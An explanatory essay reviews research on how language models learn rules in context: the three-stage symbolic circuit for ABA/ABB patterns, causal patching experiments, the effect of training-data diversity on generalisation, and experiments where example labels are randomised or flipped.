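The first stage works because an attention head can use one kind of information to choose where to attend and copy another kind from there. The attention weight depends on whether two words are the same, but the value contains only the earlier word's position in its group. The head's output is therefore the same whether the repeated word is "lamp" or "stone".

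The retrieval heads do the reverse, matching on the variable and moving the word. Computer scientists call this indirection. The variable acts as a pointer to where the word is stored and does not contain the word itself.

The last stage needs a link between A and "glove". Based on earlier research, Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a vector for the variable to the residual stream at the word's position. Smolensky's method multiplied role and filler vectors, so that one grid of numbers could represent a whole sentence, including who loves whom. A transformer has a separate vector for each word, so addition may be enough.

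### Separating the variable from the word

It is easy to mistake activity that encodes "glove" for activity that encodes A, because the two normally go together. Yang and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts. With the lamp words, the prompts look like this:

| Prompt | Text | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lamp river lamp; stone cup stone; glove tree ? | ABA | glove |
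| Rule changed | river lamp lamp; cup stone stone; tree glove ? | ABB | glove |
| Word changed | lamp river lamp; stone cup stone; tree glove ? | ABA | tree |

To find heads that encode variables, the experimenters copy a head's activity from the rule-changed prompt into the original. Both prompts have the answer "glove", so copying activity that encodes the answer word makes no difference. Copying activity that encodes the variable changes A to B, so the model should answer "tree", the second word in the original's last line. To find heads that encode words, they copy activity from the word-changed prompt instead. The variable is A in both prompts, so only a head that encodes the word can change the answer to "tree".

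The causal mediation score measures how far such a copy moves the model towards the new answer. It uses logits, the scores a model gives each token before it converts them into probabilities:

$$s = \big[\ell_{\text{after}}(\text{tree}) - \ell_{\text{after}}(\text{glove})\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{before}}(\text{tree}) - \ell_{\text{before}}(\text{glove})\big]$$

Suppose "glove" has a logit of 5 and "tree" a logit of 2 before the copy, and these change to 3 and 6 after it. The score is (6 − 3) − (2 − 5) = 3 + 3 = 6. When two logits differ by 3, the model assigns one token e³, or about 20, times the probability of the other. The copy therefore changes the odds from about 20 to 1 for "glove" to about 20 to 1 for "tree".

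In Llama-3.1 70B, single heads have much smaller effects. The best abstraction heads score roughly 0.5, and the best heads of the other two types score around 1, so the answer depends on many heads together. The scores still form the expected pattern. Variables matter first in the early layers, at the third word of each example, and then in the middle layers, at the gap. Words matter later, also at the gap.

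### Checking the three stages

The scores show that changing these heads changes the answer in the predicted way. Yang and colleagues used three other methods to check what the heads do.

The researchers first looked at where the heads attended. At the third word of an example, the abstraction heads mostly attended to the first word in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. At the gap, the symbolic induction heads attended to the third word of each example, and the retrieval heads attended to the word the model was about to repeat.

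They then compared the heads' outputs across prompts. If a head encodes variables, two prompts with the same variable should produce similar outputs even when the words differ. If it encodes words, the outputs should be similar when the words are the same. The correlations with these two predictions were as follows:

| Heads | Prediction from variables | Prediction from words |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
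| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two types of head mainly encode variables, but their outputs also contain traces of the words. To see whether these traces obscured the rule, Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the rule from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different words. The decoder was right more than 98% of the time, so part of the output represents the rule in nearly the same way whatever the words are. Even so, in an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the model probably only approximates the three stages.

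As a last check, the experimenters disabled attention heads, of which the model has more than 5,000. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types soon brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. When they disabled random heads, or low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same effect.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the circuit in 12 other open models. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples, and all had the three types of heads. The GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did poorly and had few or no abstraction heads.

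One result suggests that the circuit is less like general reasoning about variables than the name "symbolic induction head" implies. The name comes from the idea that these heads work like ordinary induction heads, but on variables, finding what came after B last time. In ABA and ABB, however, the gap always comes after B and is always in third place, so the heads could instead be finding what filled the third place last time. Yang and colleagues separated the two explanations by testing longer patterns such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' keys correlated more strongly with the prediction from place (0.73) than with the prediction from the previous variable (0.29), and the result for their queries was similar.

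The first stage also records position, so the circuit seems to represent ABA as something like "the third column repeats the first". This might distinguish "repeat the first word" from "repeat the word two places back", which fit the lamp examples equally well, though only a longer last group would show which rule the circuit follows.

### From no examples to ten

Llama-3.1 70B already reaches 95% accuracy after two examples, which makes it hard to see what each example contributes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) therefore studies smaller models that need more examples. Google's Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

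Wessel found the three stages in Gemma after just one example, when the model still got most answers wrong. As the number of examples rose from one to ten, the heads' scores rose as much as eightfold. The strongest symbolic induction head went from 0.9 to 7.4 on ABB prompts. The leading heads stayed largely the same. Llama 3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. In Qwen 3-4B, the order of the leading heads changed more, though mostly among heads that were already important.

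Wessel then tested whether the circuit could already work after one example if it received a stronger signal. The method was to record the activity of the three types of heads in a ten-example prompt and patch it into a one-example prompt with the same final words. In Gemma, this raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. Patching the same number of heads from outside the circuit lowered it. The results for ABA show what each stage contributes:

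| What Wessel patched into a one-example ABA prompt | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 60% | 27% |
| All three types of heads | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% | 85% | 86% |
| Symbolic induction heads only | 71% | 83% | 83% |
| Symbolic induction heads only, from a prompt with different words | 54% | 83% | 56% |

The jump to 88% is less informative than it looks, because the patch came from a ten-example prompt with the same answer. In that prompt, the retrieval heads had already found the answer, and patching them alone raises accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that if the patch merely supplied the answer, accuracy would reach 99%, as it does with ten real examples. But Wessel also suggests that accuracy falls short of 99% because the analysis missed some heads, and that could also explain the shortfall if the patch did merely supply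 the answer.

The bottom row of the table is better evidence, because a prompt with different words can't supply the answer. In Llama, changing the words makes no difference, so the symbolic induction heads seem to carry the rule in a form that works with any words. Gemma gets 69% of the improvement it would get from a prompt with the same words, and Qwen gets 52%. In these two models, the signal depends partly on the rule and partly on the particular words.

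Wessel also tried prompts with no examples, such as "glove^tree^", which don't indicate a rule. Gemma followed ABA 1% of the time and ABB 8% of the time. Patching activity from ten-example prompts into 16 of its 208 heads raised these figures to 56% and 73%. The model completed the same two words with "glove" or "tree" depending on which rule the patched activity came from. But this patched activity, too, contained the answer. When Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with different words, accuracy on ABA reached 23% in Gemma and 39% in Llama and barely changed in Qwen.

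The last test used a function vector, a summary of a model's activity on a task that can make the model perform the same task in another prompt. Yang and colleagues had found that these vectors come largely from the symbolic induction heads. Wessel made one for each rule by averaging the output of 29 heads over many ten-example prompts, which removes most of the information about individual words. Adding the ABA vector to Gemma's residual stream in a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%.

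| Condition, with no examples in the prompt | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

With the symbolic induction heads disabled, the vector works equally well on ABB, but accuracy on ABA falls from 86% to 65%, so it can fully replace the heads' output for ABB but only partly for ABA. It can't replace the retrieval heads, which are still needed to turn the variable into a word. These results fit the three-stage account well, and unlike the patches from matching prompts, the vector doesn't contain the answer. But Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get them. At its original size, it raised accuracy on ABA only to 2%, so the test shows what the later stages can do with a very strong signal but doesn't establish what they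 do in normal use.

### Building a rule or selecting one

The results bear on whether the model builds a new procedure as it reads the examples or uses them to select a rule already in its weights, with each further example making the choice clearer. If the model built the procedure from the examples, you would expect different heads to take over as examples accumulate, and you wouldn't expect a prompt without examples to contain anything that a function vector could activate.

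Wessel concludes that the circuit exists before the model sees any examples and that the examples strengthen its signal. I think that is right about the machinery, but it doesn't mean the weights contain ABA as a finished rule. ABA and ABB use largely the same machinery and differ in which place the first stage records. The weights seem to contain operations for finding an identical word, recording its place, carrying that information to the gap and fetching the word. The examples determine the place. On the scale from copying to inference, this is closest to combining known operations.

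If other in-context learning works like this, the effect of a few examples depends heavily on what the model has already learned in training. A prompt could then bring out a complicated behaviour without containing enough information to teach it, because it only has to activate operations the model already has. Testing a model on one set of examples would also reveal little about what behaviour other sets might bring out. Wessel similarly suggests that in-context learning depends partly on which circuits the weights contain and what provides their input.

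### What a three-column table leaves open

Wessel describes the task as essentially a three-column table with a copy operation, which limits how far the conclusions generalize. Letter-string puzzles are harder. In one version, "b c d" becomes "a c d" because the first letter moves back one place in the alphabet. The model has to apply the same change to new letters. After two examples, Gemma always got the last letter right, which it could copy, but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time.

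The three stages appear in these puzzles too, and Gemma's strongest symbolic induction head and strongest retrieval head are the same ones as in the ABA task. The abstraction heads are mostly different, which suggests that the later stages are fairly general but the model needs separate heads to recognise each kind of relation. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, but there the importance of individual heads for one relation barely correlated with their importance for another, and some correlations were negative. Wessel didn't repeat the patching between prompts of different lengths with letter strings, so it is less certain whether examples merely strengthen an existing signal there.

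Models may not use this circuit at all on harder tasks. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained transformers on arithmetic in which the tokens are variables that stand for different elements in each sequence. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy and could handle algebraic structures they had not been trained on. They used several specialised methods. One head copied answers, another mechanism recognised the element that leaves others unchanged, as zero does in addition, and a third ruled out answers by tracking which elements belonged together. This is reasoning about variables, but the methods the models learned depended on the structure of the task.

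Yang and colleagues present their circuit as a possible resolution of the dispute that Fodor and Pylyshyn began in 1988. In their view, networks don't need built-in symbols, but they learn to reason abstractly only by developing their own. The circuit's representation of a role stays nearly the same whatever fills it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that networks lacked such representations. But systematicity also requires combining roles into larger structures, and an ABA problem has no such structure. Lake and Baroni's network failed on queries where it had to work out which words belonged together before applying a function, and a circuit that looks up a column and copies a word would not help with that.

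Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. These networks also developed abstraction heads, but they used a rotation of the residual stream instead of the other two types of head. The rotation moves the correct word into the part of the stream that the output depends on.

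## How training data decide whether a network learns the rule

It is hard to find out why Llama developed its circuit for ABA patterns, because that would mean retraining it on different text. Li and Webb instead trained small networks from scratch and varied the data one feature at a time. The training data determined whether networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy represented the rule separately from the words.

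### The flip rate

Each of Li and Webb's prompts contains one complete group and the first two words of another. For example, the answer to "lamp river lamp glove tree" would be "glove". The words are arbitrary tokens, and the networks use the GPT-2 Small architecture, with roughly 90 million weights.

Accuracy doesn't show how a network gets its answers, so Li and Webb also changed its internal activity. ABA and ABB examples made of the same two words first differ at the third word. Li and Webb recorded the residual stream there in 1,000 ABA prompts and took the average, then did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the words and leaves the difference that the rule makes. In a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activity **z** at the third word, in every layer at once:

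$$\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} - \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{ABA}} + \bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{ABB}}$$

The prompt still reads "lamp river lamp glove tree", but a network that keeps the rule separate from the words should now answer "tree". The flip rate is the percentage of test prompts for which the network gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate is good evidence that the network represents the rule separately from the words, but a low one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network could represent the rule in a form that varies with the words, which an average would miss.

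### Words tied to one role

Normally, any word in Li and Webb's data could be A in one prompt and B in another. In one experiment, they made some words exclusive, so that half of these appeared only as A and half only as B. When every word is exclusive, a network can succeed without comparing the third word with the two before it. It can learn which words are A-words, then answer with the first word of the unfinished group if the third word is an A-word, and with the second otherwise.

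The flip rate fell from 98% with no exclusive words to nearly zero when all words were exclusive. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near its maximum throughout, so the usual test on fresh examples from the same source would not have revealed the difference.

Li and Webb then swapped the roles without changing the rule, so that words which had only been A now appeared only as B. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained without exclusive words did well on this test, and networks trained only on exclusive words failed it. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed regardless of how many words had been exclusive. This is probably because a network has to learn every word's role separately to use the shortcut, while comparing two words takes the same procedure for any vocabulary.

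The 98% figure calls for some caution. Li and Webb's plots of training with exclusive words are for a vocabulary of 100, but elsewhere they report a flip rate of only 5% for that vocabulary without any bias, measured when accuracy first reached 95%. The 98% probably comes from later in training or from a larger vocabulary. Li and Webb also measured the flip rate in this experiment on prompts with swapped roles, so it isn't fully independent of the behavioural test.

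### More words, more rules, more training

Li and Webb varied diversity in three other ways, and the flip rate rose each time:

| What they varied | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

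The networks with 200 training prompts are the least interesting, because they memorised the prompts and failed on new ones. Comparing networks trained on two rules with those trained on ten is more informative, since both kinds solved their tasks. But the two rules were the three-word patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-word patterns such as ABABA and ABCBA, so the greater length, as well as the number of rules, may have contributed to the rise from 5% to 95%.

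With small vocabularies, the flip rate also depended on when Li and Webb measured it. A network with a 50-word vocabulary reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still zero, and the flip rate rose only after about six and a half times as much training. This resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise only after much more training. Unlike in grokking, this network was already answering new prompts correctly before the flip rate rose.

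Li and Webb describe the earlier solution as based on simple word statistics, but don't identify it. Without exclusive words, how often a word appears in each role gives no information about the rule. The network may have first learned a separate comparison for each of the 50 words, and only later a single comparison that works for all of them. A much smaller network, with half a million weights, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as its accuracy levelled off, although its accuracy took longer to level off. Li and Webb think this network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

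The design of the network mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling variables, such as the separate vectors for queries, keys and values, flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. They then tried a multilayer perceptron, a network with no attention, in which each layer combines all the numbers from the layer before. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

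The result is surprising because the circuit in Llama depends on attention heads at every stage. Nobody yet knows how the perceptron represents the rule. Li and Webb suspect that their transformers would need training on more varied rules to apply a rule with attention heads like Llama's instead of with a rotation.

Diversity also had an effect, though a weaker one, on a task where the network must remember which description belongs to which name. For example, after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it should predict "tall". When each word could serve only as a name or only as a description, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%.

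### Letters that change their meaning

The arithmetic task in *In-Context Algebra* takes the same idea further, because no token has a fixed meaning. Todd and colleagues wrote it as lists of facts such as "ab = c", in which 16 letters stand for the elements of groups. A group is a set with an operation that obeys certain laws, and the hours on a clock under addition are one example. The letter *b* might mean three o'clock in one list and seven o'clock in the next, so memorizing a single meaning for *b* doesn't help the network.

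When numbers have fixed tokens, networks often learn arithmetic by arranging the numbers geometrically, for instance around a circle. Todd and colleagues found no such arrangement in their networks, which worked out answers from the relations between facts in the list.

Removing fixed meanings prevented one shortcut but left others available. In most of the groups in training, "ab = c" implies "ba = c", so a network can often answer by copying a fact with its letters reversed. In some groups the order matters, so the copied answer can be wrong. More than 97% of the time, the attention head responsible for copying favoured whichever letter it attended to, including when that letter was the wrong answer. The network was least accurate when it had to chain several facts together, at about 60%, compared with at least 92% for the other methods. It learned to copy early in training and learned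 to chain facts last.

The network could handle unfamiliar groups but not magmas, which are sets with an operation that need not obey any laws. This failure doesn't count against the network, because the known products in an arbitrary magma don't determine a missing one.

### Estimating a slope from one example

Predicting points on a line is a simpler task that allows an exact comparison between a learner that remembers its training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a finite set of such tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In the simplest version, each task is a slope *w*, and the prompt gives examples of *x* and *y* with *y* = *wx* plus random noise. The learner has to estimate the slope and predict *y* for a new *x*.

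Suppose that every training task had a slope of either +1 or −1, that the noise has a variance σ² of 0.25, and that the prompt contains one example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5. A memorising predictor considers only the slopes from training and weights each by how well it fits:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(y-w_i x)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-(y-w_i x)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The slope +1 predicts *y* = 1 and misses by 0.5, which gives it a weight of e^(−0.5), or about 0.607. The slope −1 misses by 1.5 and gets e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. Divided by their total, the weights become 98.2% for +1 and 1.8% for −1, so the estimate is 0.982 − 0.018, or about 0.96.

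A generalising predictor allows any slope. If it assumes that slopes follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with variance one, its best estimate is

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \frac{xy}{x^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

This method is called ridge regression. The example alone suggests a slope of 0.5, and the assumption that small slopes are more common lowers the estimate to 0.4.

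Each answer is the best one given its assumption about which tasks are possible. If only +1 and −1 ever occur, then 0.5 is almost certainly a noisy observation of 1, and the memorising predictor's answer is correct. But if the prompt comes from a new task whose slope really is 0.5, then after ten examples identical to the first, the generalising predictor estimates 0.49, while the memorising predictor estimates 1.00 and assigns more probability to that wrong slope with each further example.

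Raventós and colleagues used tasks with eight slopes each and prompts with up to 16 examples. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, so they did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers behaved more like ridge regression, and with around 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks they about matched its performance on new tasks. This happened even though memorising would have given a lower error on the training tasks.

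Adding more examples of the same tasks, by contrast, helped the transformers with new tasks only when the number of training tasks was above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. Below that threshold, the extra examples made them worse at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so this threshold can't be used to estimate one for language models directly.

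The number of tasks is only one measure of diversity. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Specialization-Generalization Transition in Exemplar-Based In-Context Learning*, used a different one and found a similar transition, from networks that could learn only tasks like those in training to networks that could learn any task of the same general type. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that with the right kind of variety, a network can generalise even to tasks that could not have occurred in training.

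### Loss against complexity

Why would a network learn to generalise when memorising gives a lower training error? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off. They model a transformer's prediction as a blend of the two predictors. The balance depends on the number of training steps, *N*, and the number of tasks, *D*:

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

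The memorising predictor gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the generalising predictor gets the rest. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is on the training tasks. The last term is the penalty for the memorising predictor's greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues define complexity as the length of the shortest program that could implement the predictor, and estimate it by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fit α, β and γ to the transformers' behaviour.

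Suppose the complexity penalty is 5 and the loss term has reached 3. Then η is −2, the memorising predictor has a weight of 12%, and the blended estimate in the one-example problem is about 0.47. With more training, the loss term grows but the penalty stays the same. Once the loss term reaches 7, η is 2, the memorising predictor has a weight of 88%, and the estimate is about 0.90. So the network would generalise first and memorise later.

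Adding tasks works against memorising. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity penalty grows. Its loss advantage also shrinks, because a large set of remembered slopes leaves few gaps. In the regression experiments, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions, using three fitted numbers.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object that this framework assumes a preference for simplicity rather than deriving it. They work out the competition from the data alone, for documents whose words come at random from one of *D* topics. The generalising predictor only has to count the words so far. If a word has occurred *C* times among the first *t* words, and the vocabulary has *K* words, its estimate for that word is

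$$\frac{C+1}{t+K}$$

The counting rule works for any topic. The memorising predictor needs the probability of each word in each topic, or 16,384 numbers for 512 topics and 32 words. A learner can find the counting rule by estimating a 32 × 32 table of 1,024 numbers, however many topics there are. The counting rule therefore emerges first, and memorising takes over only when there are more training tokens than numbers describing the topics. Transformers closely followed these predictions, which had no fitted parameters.

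Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies changed in the opposite direction, from a shortcut to the rule. The difference probably comes from which solutions the training data favour. In regression, memorising gives a lower training error, so there is always some pressure to abandon the general solution. In ABA problems without exclusive words, the rule is always right, so keeping it doesn't raise the training error. This explains why the rule lasts, but not why the shortcut came first. A single comparison for all words would seem to need a shorter program than a separate comparison for each word, so program length may be a poor guide to how easily a transformer learns a solution. Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple link between program length and ease of learning a crucial limitation.

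The experiments agree more about the effect of network size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that their small transformers needed more tasks to generalise when made wider or deeper. Li and Webb's network, which skipped the shortcut, fits this pattern because it had only half a million weights. A larger network may need more diverse data to learn the same rule.

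Researchers agree less on whether generalisation lasts. Raventós and colleagues reported that above their threshold, further training kept moving transformers towards the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted back to memorising even with many tasks, though the time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks and could become practically infinite. According to Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, any sufficiently powerful network must eventually memorise a fixed set of topics. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest how to reconcile these results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it, and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of tasks. Between the two, the network generalised for a while and then memorised. Above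 the higher one it kept generalising, apparently because it couldn't store so many different tasks.

### People and transformers on the same task

People respond to training data in a similar way. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) showed participants a ring of seven pictures and seven digits around a central picture. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the central picture, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they saw the right answer after each trial. They could discover the rule or memorise a digit for each picture.

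One group saw a different central picture in each of the 150 training trials, while the most repetitive group saw the same one 139 times. Both groups did about equally well in training. The researchers then tested the rule with new pictures, and tested memory with familiar pictures that had no copy in the ring. They also trained small transformers on an equivalent task. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

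| Learner and training | New pictures (needs the rule) | Familiar pictures (needs memory) |
|---|---|---|
| People, all pictures different | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, mostly one picture | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, all pictures different | Nearly 100% | About 10% |
| Transformers, mostly one picture | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers also switched strategies at about the same level of repetition, when the most common picture appeared in 25 of the 150 trials. When half the trials had varied pictures and half had repetitive ones, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both the rule and the individual answers.

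The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied trials first did better with new pictures than people who saw the repetitive trials first, and remembered familiar ones just as well. The transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. If large models did the same, later training on narrow data could erase a general rule learned from diverse data. However, these transformers had only two layers with one attention head per layer, and Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn that scale and pre-training may change the outcome.

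Their results also seem to conflict with Li and Webb's on architecture, because none of the networks without attention learned the rule. But these networks were tiny, because the researchers had matched them to a small transformer, and were trained for 5,000 steps. Li and Webb's perceptron had about 17 million weights and trained for much longer on a different task. Attention may therefore make a rule much easier to learn without being necessary.

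### Systematic by training

Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms in networks. Their conclusion partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued that nothing in a network's design guarantees that someone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Fodor and McLaughlin as saying that the theory of networks is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic wiring. Li and Webb's networks illustrate this, since the same design and training method produced both kinds.

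But diverse data can explain why a particular network is systematic. If the words, roles and rules vary enough, shortcuts either fail or are harder to implement than the rule. Diverse data reliably produced systematic networks in Li and Webb's task, which is the result Woydt and colleagues had said would count against the 1988 argument. Too little diversity may also explain some failures of Lake and Baroni's network, whose training languages varied the meanings of words far more than the kinds of function. Lack of diversity can't be the full explanation, though, because that network did worse when Goodale and Mascarenhas made its training rules more evenly varied in length.

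Griffiths, Lake, Webb and colleagues (2025) apply a similar explanation to people in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They note that networks become more systematic when they learn from data that symbolic systems generated, such as language and computer code, and that human experience is also full of such systems. On this view, symbols describe the problems that minds have to solve, and a mind could solve them without being a symbol system. Everyone who understands "dogs chase cats" would then also understand "cats chase dogs" because nobody grows up with a language in which only one of them makes sense.

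Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted more than an explanation from data. They thought the way minds are built rules out such gaps, whereas the explanation from data implies that a mind with narrow enough experience would have them. The people who saw mostly one picture don't show such a gap, because they had only failed to discover a rule. They could presumably have understood "three steps clockwise from the dog" as easily as "three steps clockwise from the cat" if someone had told them. Someone with the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn meant would be able to understand one of these instructions but not the other.

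The classical theory doesn't strictly guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* describes an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who imagines a computer with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Having the symbols doesn't force the computer to form every combination of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that other researchers, dissatisfied with a theory that is systematic only by default, looked for a version that makes systematicity unavoidable.

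Both explanations therefore need further assumptions, but the one from data needs more. A symbol system becomes unsystematic only if it has additional rules, while a network can become unsystematic whenever a shortcut works on its training data, and real data contain many such shortcuts. Large language models learn from extremely varied text but still have these gaps. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Varied pre-training doesn't guarantee that a refusal learned later will carry over to these changes, so developers would have to include them in safety training too, or test for them separately.

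## Examples that contradict what the model knows

Large language models learn from such varied text that most tasks in a prompt resemble something in their training data. Given film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", a model may label the next review correctly without having learned anything from the examples. To find out what the examples contribute, researchers make them contradict what the model knows, for instance by labelling praise "negative" or writing that 1 + 1 = 3. A model that follows the examples then gives a different answer from one that relies on what it learned in training.

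### Random labels

Early evidence suggested that models hardly use the way examples pair texts with labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. When they replaced the correct labels of the 16 examples in each prompt with random ones, scores fell by no more than five percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

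Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that models mostly use the examples to identify the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format to follow. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about models that process sound. Shuffled labels made transcription worse, but mattered much less in tasks with only two or four possible answers, such as recognising a speaker's emotion.

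Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities at issue. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the texts and the labels, without using the information about which label goes with which text, and then answering from earlier knowledge. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairings. A model that only recognises tasks satisfies

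$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

so its answer stays the same if someone shuffles the labels among the examples.

The random-label result might seem to show that models only recognise tasks, but a model that can learn new mappings could behave in the same way. Suppose a model considers two possibilities, that the labels have their usual meanings or that someone has flipped them, and allows for mistakes in 20% of labels either way. Before it sees any examples, it considers the usual meanings 1,000 times as probable. Each label that fits them multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each label that contradicts them divides the odds by 4. After *a* labels that fit and *b* that don't, the odds in favour of the usual meanings are

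$$1000 \times 4^{\,a-b}$$

With 16 random labels, about eight fit the usual meanings and eight don't, so the odds stay around 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual meanings and the model labels reviews in the usual way. With 16 flipped labels, the odds become more than four million to one in favour of the flipped meanings. Random labels barely change this model's answers even though it uses every pairing. The random-label test measures what a model can do by recognition alone, but doesn't show what it would do with pairings that consistently support a different mapping.

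Pan and colleagues therefore also replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, changed which symbol stood for which label from prompt to prompt, and removed any description of the task. They tested three families of models on 16 datasets. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Accuracy with abstract labels increased with both, and with 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones.

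Even abstract labels don't fully isolate task learning. To label reviews 0 or 1, a model that already understands praise and criticism only has to work out which number stands for each. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this matching could be an advanced form of task recognition.

### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed all the labels in prompts with 32 examples, so that the examples contradicted what the models already knew. The usual label still counted as correct, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. Averaged over six tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, as if the examples and its earlier knowledge had cancelled out. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which lost little.

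Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override earlier knowledge comes with scale, but the type of training mattered too. With flipped labels, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%, while versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance. The fine-tuned versions could still learn a mapping, since they did better than the originals when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but they relied more on what ordinary labels mean. Such training doesn't always have this effect, because text-davinci-002 belonged to a family of models that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

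These models are now obsolete, and more recent tests mostly use small open ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of sentences from film reviews correctly. With eight flipped examples it got 47.4%, which is close to chance. However, its accuracy fell as the number of flipped examples rose, and the paper tried no more than eight. The prompts also began by telling the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which conflicted with the flipped examples.

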